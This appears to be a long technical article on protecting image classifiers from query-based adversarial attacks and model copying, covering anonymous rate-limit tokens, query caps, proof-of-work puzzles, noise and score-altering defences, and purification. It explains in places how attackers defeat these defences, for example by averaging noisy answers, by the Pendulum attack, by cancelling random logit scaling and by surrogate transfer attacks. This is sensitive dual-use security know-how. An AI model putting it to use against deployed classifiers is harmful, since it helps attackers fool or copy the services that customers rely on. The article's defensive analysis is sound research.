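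A common version uses RSA signatures. Suppose the issuer's public key is the modulus 33 with exponent 3, and its secret exponent is 7. (Real keys have hundreds of digits, and real schemes hash the number first.) The device picks the token 5 and the disguise 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The issuer signs this by computing 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28. The device divides 28 by its disguise and gets the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the token. The issuer saw 7 and 28, the service sees 5 and 14, and nobody can link the two pairs without knowing the disguise.

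Apple uses this method for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. According to *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a device first proves that it is genuine and receives a long-lived token. The device exchanges this token for batches of about 50 single-use tokens, and Apple enforces the daily quota during the exchange. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the device's network address. Zhou and colleagues also found that tokens copied from one Mac worked on another, a flaw Apple has since fixed.

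Single-use tokens have to be signed one by one, and the issuer can't cancel them afterwards. Two newer schemes issue a single credential that is good for many queries. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the device derives up to a fixed number of unlinkable tokens from it. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential holds a hidden balance, and the service returns a new credential with the remaining balance after each query. Cloudflare measured the costs:

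| Scheme | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Server time per use | Data sent by the customer per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use RSA tokens | 2.69 s | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.79 ms | 1,867 bytes |

All three take little time compared with the 50 milliseconds that Li and colleagues measured for classifying one image. Neither newer scheme is a finished standard. ARC was still a working-group draft in March 2026, when Yun (2026) published *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. Schlesinger reports in the slides *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT to limit requests from AI agents.

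Tokens hide who sent a query but not what it contains. They therefore work with Blacklight, which can refuse queries without identifying the sender. But the provider can still link queries by their content, such as 200 nearly identical frames from one camera. Tokens work just as well with encrypted queries, but a cap on the number of queries is then almost the only defence left. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) notes that any control that depends on the abuser's identity, such as a list of banned users, is incompatible with anonymous access.

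ACT offers a partial substitute. The provider could deduct one credit for an ordinary query and 20 for a suspicious one, or end a session by refusing to return a credential. Cloudflare suggests this because an attack may become apparent only over many requests. But the provider must judge each query on its own to decide how many credits to deduct, and a slightly altered image usually looks ordinary.

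### What a cap of 1,000 queries a day achieves

Suppose each person may send 1,000 queries a day and an attack needs 10,000. With one identity, the attack takes ten days. With 50 identities, the attacker can send 50,000 queries a day, so the attack needs only 200 from each and finishes on the first day. In general, it takes

days = queries needed / (daily cap × number of identities), rounded up.

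The cryptography guarantees that nobody spends more tokens than they received, but the attester decides who receives them. If each new identity requires a $2 phone number, the attacker's other 49 identities cost $98. If each requires a $400 phone, they cost $19,600, although the attacker can reuse the phones. Educated Guesswork reports that Apple, for its Private Access Tokens (a version of Privacy Pass for websites), checks that the device is genuine Apple hardware and that its owner's account is in good standing.

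Strict checks also have drawbacks. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says Apple's tokens show that rate limits work, but objects to the tokens' dependence on device checks. It also warns that, under an earlier proposal, whoever ran the checks would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable.

A deposit can take the place of an identity check. In a proposal by Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a customer deposits money once and then sends numbered requests anonymously, with a proof that the deposit covers them. Each request also reveals one point on a secret straight line,

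y = k + a × x,

where k is the customer's secret key, x is computed from the message, and a depends on k and the request's number. One point says nothing about k, but using the same number for two different messages reveals two points on the same line. If k = 7 and a = 3, for example, the points might be (2, 13) and (5, 22). Anyone can then draw the line, read off the 7 and claim the deposit.

This prevents customers from overspending, but an attacker can deposit more. At the $1.50 per thousand queries quoted earlier, 10,000 queries cost $15. Replies to the proposal also point out that response times and lengths might let the provider link requests.

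The larger difficulty is that most current attacks need far fewer than 10,000 queries. DPAttack needs a median of 39, so one honest-looking user with a cap of 1,000 queries a day could make about 25 adversarial examples daily. The attacks by Xue and colleagues on encrypted classifiers would also have succeeded within one day's allowance. A cap low enough to interrupt such attacks would also stop many ordinary customers.

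Caps are more useful against model copying, which takes longer. Kanpak and colleagues found that making a copy that agreed with their four-class news classifier 90% of the time took about 12,000 label-only queries, while an exact copy took 769 when the classifier returned scores. Each member organisation's total allowance would have to be below about 1,300 queries to stop nine of ten members from pooling theirs to make the label-only copy. For a classifier with 77 classes, the limit was about 22,000.

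They preferred a cap to adding random errors to the labels, because errors hurt honest customers as much as attackers. With enough errors to reduce the news copy's agreement to 77%, the classifier itself was right only 37% of the time, less often than if it had always predicted the most common class.

Somebody also has to count the queries, which in this system reveals who asks and how often, even though the queries stay encrypted. The server could keep the count, but a dishonest server could refuse to. The organisations that help to decrypt answers could do it instead, but if each answer needs only some of them, a customer can spread queries over different groups. Kanpak and colleagues therefore recommend either involving every organisation in every answer or running a separate counting service that they all trust.

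### Making each query cost work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring computing time from customers instead of setting a fixed limit. Before customers can read an answer, their computer has to find a string that, added to a given text, produces a hash beginning with a certain number of zeros. With k binary zeros, this takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, while the provider can check the solution with a single hash.

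The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the customer's queries have revealed about the training data. To estimate this, the provider trains a group of models, 50 of them for CIFAR-10, and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the answer reveals more, and the query adds more to the customer's running total. The provider compares that total with the one expected from an honest customer after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle rises exponentially with the difference between the two totals.

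Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on model copying. On CIFAR-10, the times were:

| Sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Knockoff (unrelated photographs) | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| DataFree (synthetic images) | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |
| Jacobian (altered copies of real test images) | 9,000 | 148 s | 200 s | 30.5% |
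| MixMatch (real test images) | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The honest customer waited 23% longer, while Knockoff took more than six hours instead of two and a half minutes. But MixMatch, which produced by far the best copy, was delayed no more than an honest customer because it sent the same kind of pictures. The puzzles mainly slow down attackers who don't have realistic data.

Someone searching for an adversarial example starts from a realistic picture. The closest case in the table is the Jacobian attack, which also sends slightly altered copies. It took only 35% longer, though on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it took almost eight times as long. Hard-label attacks might be slowed more because they spend most of their queries near the border between two classes, where the voting models are likely to disagree, but Dziedzic and colleagues did not test this. Even at Knockoff's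 average of 2.7 seconds per query, 39 queries would take less than two minutes.

If the provider's records were stolen, this method would expose less about customers than a query store would. The provider needs to keep only one number for each customer, so a thief would learn how unusual a customer's queries were but not what they showed. However, the provider still has to read each picture to score it and know which customer sent it. An attacker with many accounts could also keep the total for each account low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest scoring each query separately, without a running total, but leave this to future work.

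If queries are encrypted, the provider can't adjust the puzzle's difficulty for each query and would have to give everyone the same puzzle. To make a 39-query attack take an hour on one computer, each puzzle would have to take about 92 seconds, and every honest customer would wait that long for each picture.

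## Can a classifier frustrate attacks without storing any queries?

A provider can also make an attacker's search harder by changing its answers. The attacker in the cat example learned something from a change of 0.0002 in a score, whereas an honest customer mainly wants to know that the picture shows a cat. Making every score slightly less precise therefore hurts the attacker much more than the customer. This defence doesn't need a query store, so there is no record of customers' pictures to steal, search or probe.

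### Noise on the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add a small random number to every value in the picture before classifying it, with new random numbers for each query. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. Doubling the noise lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on ImageNet.

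Six attacks were tested on 250 ImageNet photographs, three using scores and three using only labels, with up to 20,000 queries each. Noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. The noise works against label-only attacks because they send many pictures close to the border between two classes, where a tiny change can alter the label. On CIFAR-10, it changed the label for about a quarter of the queries in these attacks, but only 2% of ordinary pictures.

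### How much averaging it takes

An attacker can send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers, so that the noise mostly cancels out. Suppose a test step truly changes the gap between two scores by 0.002, and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Subtracting one noisy answer from another gives noise of 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028. A single pair of queries then shows the right direction only about 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by √n, so the signal equals the noise when

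0.02 × √2 / √n = 0.002, which gives n = 2 × (0.02 / 0.002)² = 200.

The attacker therefore needs 400 queries for one comparison, and still gets the direction right only about 84% of the time. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that costs 60 cents, and a search with 100 comparisons would cost $60. The noise in this example is realistic. Byun and colleagues added input noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and measured a standard deviation of 0.04 in the gap. That standard deviation would raise the number of pairs to 800.

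Taking a bigger step is often cheaper than averaging. If a step ten times as large changes the gap by 0.02, two pairs are enough. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, base their theory on this ratio between the defender's noise, ν, and the attacker's step, μ. They proved a limit on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs, which grows in proportion to

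(ν/μ + √2/2)².

When the noise is ten times the step, this limit is about 230 times as high as with no noise. But it is an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, so it doesn't rule out a faster attack. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, noise of 0.01 hardly hindered NES when the attacker's step was also 0.01. But very large steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. Raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

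Square Attack already takes large steps. Qin and colleagues tested it against noise of 0.02 with a limit of 10,000 queries, including repeats. Averaging ten answers at each step raised its success rate from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet. Averaging lowered the success rate of NES on ImageNet from 24% to 22%, probably because the repeats left it with fewer steps.

Averaging helped HopSkipJump only when the attack could make many queries. Byun and colleagues had it send each picture several times and use the most common label. With 10,000 queries in total, sending each picture five times lowered its success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, sending each picture 20 times raised the rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

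Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can't recover the true scores, because neural networks are nonlinear. Their example is a function that sums the squares of all the values in a picture. For a blank picture with 150,528 values, the true answer is 0, but with noise of standard deviation 0.01 the average answer is 150,528 × 0.01² ≈ 15. But this error is the same for every picture, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. In real networks the error may vary between pictures, but the attacker still needs only the differences between scores.

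The perturbation budget explains part of the gap between these two sets of results. Byun and colleagues mostly limited the Euclidean length of the change, to 5 on ImageNet. In the tests above, Qin and colleagues limited the change in each value to 0.05. This allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19, which gives the attacker much more room to overcome the noise. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested both kinds of limit on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01. Square Attack succeeded on 32% of images with a Euclidean limit of 1, but on 90% with a limit of 0.05 per value.

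A provider can use more noise if it first trains the classifier on noisy pictures. Qin and colleagues raised the noise to 0.05 this way and tested the defence against attackers who had tuned their steps and repeats. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success fell from 88% to 62%, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.4%. Combining the noise with training on adversarial examples cut the attack's success to 27%, but accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 96.6% for the undefended classifier. On ImageNet, the same combination reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 58.2%, and the attack still succeeded 61% of the time.

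### Noise inside the network

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called features, to the next. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to these features rather than to the picture. The provider can choose a layer where noise greatly disturbs the attacker's measurements but rarely changes the label.

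Their analysis treats the network as a straight line near the picture. Let R be the variance that the noise adds to a score difference, divided by the variance caused by the attacker's random step. The chance that the attacker keeps a harmful step or rejects a useful one is then

arctan(√R) / π.

If the two variances are equal, the attacker chooses wrongly 25% of the time. If the noise has nine times the variance, this rises to 40%, and it can't exceed 50% however much noise is added. Nguyen and colleagues found that moving a picture towards a wrong class tends to increase R, so the defence should get stronger as an attack progresses. But they assume that the noisy network's average answer equals the original answer, and averaging works best when that is true.

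The right amount of noise varies greatly between networks. Dashtbani and colleagues used standard deviations from 0.35 to 3.0 for four networks, which reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 77.5% of images.

### Noise only on uncertain answers

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the classifier's confidence is low, meaning its highest score is below a threshold. The service then adds a random number to every score before returning the scores or the label. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

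This was very effective against targeted attacks. SimBA's success rate on ImageNet fell from 96.5% to 2% and NES's from 100% to 8%, while four hard-label attacks never succeeded. Untargeted attacks did better at the same threshold, with Square Attack succeeding on 38% of images and SimBA on 96%. Raising the threshold to 0.4 stopped SimBA and cut Square Attack's success rate to 30%, but lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. A threshold of 0.6 cut Square Attack's success rate to 15% and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

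The cat picture shows why an untargeted attack can avoid the noise. Its starting scores are cat 0.70, dog 0.25 and fox 0.05. If the fox score stays the same, the cat and dog scores meet at 0.475, so the label can change without the highest score falling below 0.3. A targeted attack has to raise the score of one chosen class, often an unlikely one, and is more likely to pass through a point where every score is low.

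Aithal and Li tested adaptive attackers who changed their step size or had more queries, but not attackers who averaged repeated answers. An attacker could also tell that a picture is below the threshold by submitting it repeatedly and getting different scores. Later results don't settle whether the defence withstands these attackers. Dashtbani and colleagues include a "boundary defense" in their comparison, but they describe it as noise on the network's outputs and mention no threshold.

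The average loss of accuracy is small, but it falls on customers with unusual or unclear pictures. With 1,000 classes and noise of 0.1, the largest random number added to a score is typically about 0.32. If the correct class had a score of 0.25 and the rest were close to zero, the customer would get an unrelated label about three times in four.

### Altered scores that keep the label

Rounding is the simplest way to make scores less useful to an attacker. Scores of 0.6999 and 0.7001 both round to 0.70 at two decimal places, which hides the effect of the attacker's first test step on the cat picture. But the attacker can take bigger steps until the rounded score changes. Returning only the label removes the scores, yet HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet photographs when Byun and colleagues tested it without any defence.

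Other methods keep the scores but make them misleading. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, adjusts the scores so that the gap the attacker sees no longer falls steadily as the picture approaches the border. In one version, the gap moves opposite to the true one, so an attacker can defeat it by searching in the opposite direction. In the other, the gap rises and falls in waves, which traps a search in the dips.

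Dashtbani and colleagues broke the wave version with their Pendulum attack. When the attack has failed to reduce the gap for a set number of steps, it switches to increasing the gap, then switches back when that stops working. On CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, though the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies the network's raw outputs (its logits) by a random number m for each query before converting them to scores. This raises the ratio between any two scores to the power m. With m = 0.5, the cat picture's scores become cat 0.54, dog 0.32 and fox 0.14. With m = 2, they become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. The order of the scores never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

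Dashtbani and colleagues used Square Attack to test how well several defences withstood averaging. The attack had 1,000 steps for each CIFAR-10 image and sent either one or ten queries per step:

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Success, one query per step | Success, ten queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 57% | 83% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 57% | 74% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 59% | 72% |
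| Noise on the logits | 0.44 | 57% | 70% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40% | 55% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36% | 43% |

Random scaling did best, but averaging is a poor way to attack it. If the service returns at least three scores with enough decimal places, the attacker can cancel m exactly. For the cat picture,

ln(cat/dog) / ln(cat/fox) = 1.03 / 2.64 = 0.39,

whatever the value of m, because m multiplies both logarithms. This number reaches zero when the dog's score catches up with the cat's, so each query gives a noise-free measure of progress. It also moves when the fox's score changes, so an attacker might do better to combine many classes. The tests above didn't include an attack of this kind.

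The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues uses the classifier's own gradients, rather than randomness, to work out which false scores would point an attacker furthest from the right direction. It then shifts the returned scores toward those false ones, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change. Each query takes about 15% longer. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 31%, compared with 43% for AAA and 47% for random scaling.

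Repeating a query doesn't help against this defence, because the false scores are the same every time. But the scores still reveal a lot. In a test on ten ImageNet pictures, the false direction was often about 50 degrees from the true one. Javeri and colleagues proved that, for very small steps, the attacker then makes the wrong choice at least 50/180 ≈ 28% of the time, so up to 72% of choices are correct. A direction 50 degrees off has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the true one, much better than the 0.13 that an attacker gets from 50 random directions with no defence. It is therefore unclear why so many attacks failed, and more might succeed with a higher query limit.

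The adaptive test doesn't settle this either, because both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary one, which means they hadn't really adapted to the defence. On another ImageNet classifier, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against the defence 34% of the time, compared with 24% for the averaging version and 30% for the Pendulum version.

None of these three defences changes the label, so they have no effect on decision-based attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such attacks need thousands of queries while score-based ones need dozens. DPAttack has largely removed that difference.

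### Fixing the noise for each picture

A provider that prefers random noise can still stop attackers from averaging it out by resending the same picture, without storing any queries. It computes the noise from a secret key and the picture, so the same picture always gets the same noise, and sending it 200 times reveals no more than sending it once.

But the attacker can send 200 slightly different pictures instead, each with a few values changed by one step on the scale from 0 to 255. If each gets different noise, averaging works almost as well as before. The provider could give near-copies the same noise, but if it adds the noise to the scores, the noise then cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another:

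(score of altered picture + noise) − (score of original + noise) = true difference.

The attacker can recover the signal whether the noise is fixed for each input or changes with every query. Fixed noise makes the attacker send varied queries instead of exact repeats, but a provider would have to store queries to notice either.

### Attacks that don't search

Making a search harder does little against an attacker who builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al., 2020) tested nine defences against such attackers. The attackers had between 1% and 100% of the training images and asked the defended classifier to label them. They trained a surrogate on those labels, used full access to the surrogate to make adversarial examples, and tried these on the target. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended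 network.

The nine included none of the defences described above, but some also relied on randomness. One, Barrage of Random Transforms, makes random changes to each picture before classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that only search through queries, partly because a little input noise may be enough to deter them. Their results therefore show how a provider can block those attacks and still be vulnerable to others.

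Byun and colleagues found the same weakness in input noise when they tested Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from other models to guide its queries. Noise of 0.01 lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet only from 100% to 61%. Using the same noise with a classifier trained on adversarial examples lowered it to 42%.

Recent evidence on these defences comes mainly from two 2026 papers, one by Dashtbani and colleagues and one by Javeri and colleagues, which share an author. They suggest that altered scores now protect better than random noise against score-based attacks with limited queries, but that only noise that can change the label has any effect on hard-label attacks. Neither paper tests current short hard-label attacks such as DPAttack.

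### What honest customers give up

These defences protect the people who send queries from anyone who might steal or search a record of their pictures. They also avoid the side channel that a shared store creates. The provider still sees each picture while classifying it, unless it combines the noise with encryption, as Xue and colleagues did. (Score noise can also hinder membership inference against the people in the training data.)

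The drawback is that every customer gets worse answers, even when no one is attacking. Random noise makes the label wrong slightly more often, and the same picture can get different labels each time it is submitted. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture, avoids much of this inconsistency, but Qin and colleagues point out that more consistent answers also help the attacker.

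Altering the scores preserves the label but can badly misstate how confident the classifier is. If the true score for cat is 0.70, random scaling with m between 0.5 and 10 raises it to at least 0.99 about 58% of the time. That hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but a doctor might use the score to decide whether a patient needs another test.

The Gradient Confusion Defense distorts scores more on average. Javeri and colleagues added up the changes to all the scores for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average total was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Their stated limit was 0.5, but the defence rescales the scores after applying that limit, which may explain the excess.

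The Pendulum attack broke AAA, but AAA still shows that a defence can alter scores without making them less useful. Dashtbani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, random scaling raised this error from 2.7% to 4.0%, while AAA reduced it to 2.2% because it also corrects overconfidence.

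## Can someone defend a classifier without seeing its parameters or training data?

Some of the defences above need the classifier's gradients or its training data. An owner who hires an outside firm to defend a classifier may not want to hand over either. A hospital, for example, may have trained its classifier on scans it isn't allowed to share. The firm then has to work from the classifier's answers, which any customer can get.

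In papers on this problem, a "privacy-preserving" defence is one that lets the defender learn little about the model or its training data. The term does not cover the privacy of customers, whose pictures the defender has to process before they reach the classifier.

### A surrogate, a detector and several purifiers

Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021), in *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*, built such a defence for classifiers that return only hard labels. It extends their face-recognition system from *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). It relies on purifiers, models that try to remove adversarial changes from a picture before the classifier sees it. Each picture goes through these steps:

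1. A detector estimates how uncertain the picture's label is. If the uncertainty is low, the picture goes straight to the classifier.
2. Otherwise, several purifiers each produce a cleaned version, and the defence averages these versions value by value.
3. The detector checks the average. If it is still too uncertain, it goes through the purifiers again.
4. After three or four rounds, depending on the dataset, the defence rejects any picture that still fails the check.

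Without a limit on the number of rounds, an attacker could send a heavily altered picture that kept the defence running for ever.

The purifiers come from earlier work. MagNet, for example, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a picture, which removes some of the adversarial change. Defense-GAN uses an image generator to produce a clean picture that resembles the input.

### Copying the classifier from its labels

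The defender can't calculate gradients for the owner's classifier. It therefore trains a surrogate model on the classifier's labels and uses this copy to make the adversarial examples needed for setting up the defence. Theagarajan and Bhanu tested three levels of prior knowledge:

| What the defender knows | Training pictures for the surrogate | Test | Original's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
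|---|---|---|---|---|
| class names and 25% of the training pictures | those pictures and generated ones | CIFAR-10 | 95.31% | 85.79% |
| class names and the general subject | public pictures of the same classes | vehicles | 94.68% | 84.51% |
| the number of classes and the general subject | photographs of other celebrities | faces of 100 celebrities | 90.32% | 74.58% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender began with 12,500 of the 50,000 training pictures. A surrogate trained on these alone was right 58.16% of the time. The defender then trained an image generator on the same pictures and used the classifier to label the generated ones. Adding the generated pictures to the training set raised the surrogate's accuracy to 85.79%.

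The celebrity test is more surprising because the surrogate's training data included no images of the people it had to recognise. The classifier labels every stranger's face as one of its 100 celebrities, and these labels reveal which features it associates with each name.

Theagarajan and Bhanu's defender had a quarter of the training data in the CIFAR-10 test and half in other tests, although they conclude that their defence needed no information about that data. For the test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs taken from 200 classes of ImageNet, the surrogate learned from the same 200 classes in ImageNet itself. The two sets may well have overlapped, although they supposedly shared no pictures.

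Training the surrogate is also model extraction. If the CIFAR-10 surrogate's training set was as large as the original, the classifier had to label about 37,500 generated pictures, which would cost about $56 at the $1.50 per thousand queries quoted earlier. The owner has kept the parameters secret but has given the defender a working copy. Anyone who steals that copy can use it to prepare transfer attacks. The owner would also have to exempt the defender from any system that detects model extraction.

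### How the detector measures uncertainty

The detector is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of likely values for each weight instead of one fixed number. The detector draws several sets of weights from these ranges to make slightly different networks, then compares their answers.

Suppose two of these networks score a picture 0.9 and 0.5 for "cat", for an average of 0.7. For each network, the defence multiplies the score by one minus the score, which gives 0.09 and 0.25. The average of these, 0.17, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which reflects how uncertain each network's own prediction is. The variance of the two scores, 0.04, is the epistemic uncertainty, which reflects how much the networks' predictions differ. If both networks had given 0.7, the aleatoric uncertainty would have been 0.21 and the epistemic uncertainty 0.

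To set the thresholds, the defender makes adversarial examples on the surrogate with a tiny budget of 1/255, measures both kinds of uncertainty for them, and sets each threshold three standard deviations below the average. Any picture whose uncertainty exceeds either threshold goes to the purifiers. These low thresholds should catch most attacks, but they also flag many harmless pictures.

With a budget of 0.05, the detector was right about 69% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet, 73% of celebrity faces, 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 94% of pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The "false positive" figures that Theagarajan and Bhanu give, 24% for Tiny ImageNet and 15% for CIFAR-10, are shares of all pictures tested, because the correct answers, false positives and misses add up to 100% on every dataset. If half of the pictures were harmless, the detector wrongly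 flagged about 48% of the harmless ones in Tiny ImageNet and 31% in CIFAR-10.

A false positive does less harm here than in a system that refuses every flagged query. One round of purification changed the classifier's label for only 0.5% to 2.6% of pictures, depending on the dataset. The pictures in this test were failed adversarial examples, so the results for ordinary photographs may differ. The defence would also reject a harmless picture that stayed above a threshold after the last round.

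The detector assumes that adversarial changes increase uncertainty. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on several Bayesian networks, including ones trained with Theagarajan and Bhanu's method, Bayes by Backprop. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial pictures, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and measured accuracy on the rest. A perfect detector would average 87.5% accuracy across all rejection rates, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

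Under attack on CIFAR-10, the Bayes by Backprop network scored about 20%, mostly rejecting ordinary pictures and keeping adversarial ones. This happened even when the attack was designed only to cause a mistake and ignored uncertainty, probably because it pushed pictures so far into the wrong class that all the sampled networks gave the same wrong answer. However, the attackers had full access to the network, which Theagarajan and Bhanu assume an attacker won't have.

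### What the tests of this defence measured

Theagarajan and Bhanu ran six black-box attacks with 1,000 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy on the attacked pictures before and after the defence cleaned them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 20.47% / 64.80% | 22.73% / 83.07% | 17.06% / 62.91% |
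| NES | 24.58% / 66.19% | 27.02% / 80.18% | 16.54% / 60.29% |
| NAttack | 15.57% / 58.25% | 16.84% / 74.60% | 11.35% / 55.72% |
| SPSA | 21.27% / 61.06% | 23.79% / 85.04% | 19.18% / 59.67% |
| Boundary Attack | 18.71% / 56.73% | 17.47% / 78.92% | 15.11% / 58.09% |
| ZOO | 23.89% / 64.33% | 25.40% / 80.39% | 18.58% / 63.90% |

The defence recovered many labels, but its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures was at least 29 percentage points below the classifier's accuracy on ordinary ones. The paper claims at least a 3.5-fold improvement, which is wrong, since accuracy under NES on CIFAR-10 rose 2.7-fold.

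All six attacks used the undefended classifier to search for adversarial pictures, and the defence received only the finished pictures. The results therefore show how well the purifiers clean up examples made for another system, but not whether an attacker could find new ones by querying the defended service. Such an attacker would also learn from rejections, because each one shows that the picture's classification was still too uncertain after the last round.

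Averaging several purifiers helped only a little. The combination reached 89.3% accuracy on traffic signs against a transfer attack with a budget of 0.1, compared with 86.2% for the best single purifier. In one test on celebrity faces, the two were 0.4 points apart, much less than the variation between runs.

Theagarajan and Bhanu did test attackers who knew parts of the defence. They measured how long two graphics processors took to make 50 successful attacks on CIFAR-10, using two standard gradient methods on a surrogate, the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD):

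| What the attacker knew | IFGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the defence | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| one purifier (ShieldNets) | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| two purifiers (MagNet and ShieldNets) | 6.65 hours | 5.4 hours |
| the detector | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| the detector, with every picture purified at least once | 34 hours | 31 hours |
| the whole defence | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |

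An attacker who knew only the detector could evade it with very slight changes to a picture, but forcing the picture through one round of purification removed them. This step would be easy to add, although every customer's picture would then go through the purifiers. It wouldn't help against an attacker who knew everything, who needed less than ten seconds for each successful attack.

Theagarajan and Bhanu point out that such an attacker violates their assumptions, which they describe as security through obscurity. But the purifiers are published methods, and an attacker can train a surrogate and a Bayesian network as the defender did. The defence is much weaker if those copies are close enough to the defender's.

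### What the theorem proves

The paper also includes a theorem about the limits of purification. Let X be the original picture, Y its true label and θ the classifier's parameters. The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on a picture, and Δ is the set of changes allowed by the perturbation budget. The theorem says that if L is continuous and the purifier's output stays within the budget around X, the purifier's loss on that picture can't be lower than

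min L(X + β, Y; θ), over all changes β in Δ.

A purifier that always returned the picture with this minimum loss would reach the limit. Such a picture exists because a continuous function has a lowest value on a closed and bounded set. But finding it directly would require the true label and the classifier's parameters, which the defender doesn't have.

Theagarajan and Bhanu support the theorem with measurements showing that pictures change less in each round and hardly at all after the third or fourth. They take this to mean that the pictures have reached the limit. But the change between rounds would also shrink if the purifiers had settled on a picture the classifier still misclassified. For example, a purifier that returned every picture untouched would show no change from the first round but offer no protection.

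### Cleaning pictures without any training data

In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) object that earlier purifiers depend on the original training data. Their defender starts without that data and uses an existing model-copying method. The method trains a generator on unrelated pictures, searches for generated pictures that the classifier labels confidently, and trains a surrogate on the classifier's outputs for them. The generated pictures then replace the original training data.

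The defence cleans each picture with a wavelet transform, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. The simplest version replaces two neighbouring values with their average and half their difference, so 100 and 104 become an average of 102 and a detail of 2. If an attacker changes the values to 103 and 101, the average is still 102 but the detail becomes −1. Setting small details to zero turns both versions into 102 and 102, which removes the attacker's change. At a sharp edge between 40 and 200, the detail is 80. An attacker who moves each value by 3 can change that detail by at most 3, so the defence can keep it.

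Wavelet cleaning doesn't work if the attacker raises both neighbours by 3, because their average also rises by 3. It therefore relies on attacks mainly affecting fine detail, as those Nayak and colleagues examined did.

On CIFAR-10, the defence keeps all the averages and the largest 16% of the details. Keeping half the details left accuracy on ordinary pictures at 82.58%, the same as with no defence, but barely weakened the attacks. Keeping none lowered accuracy to 31%.

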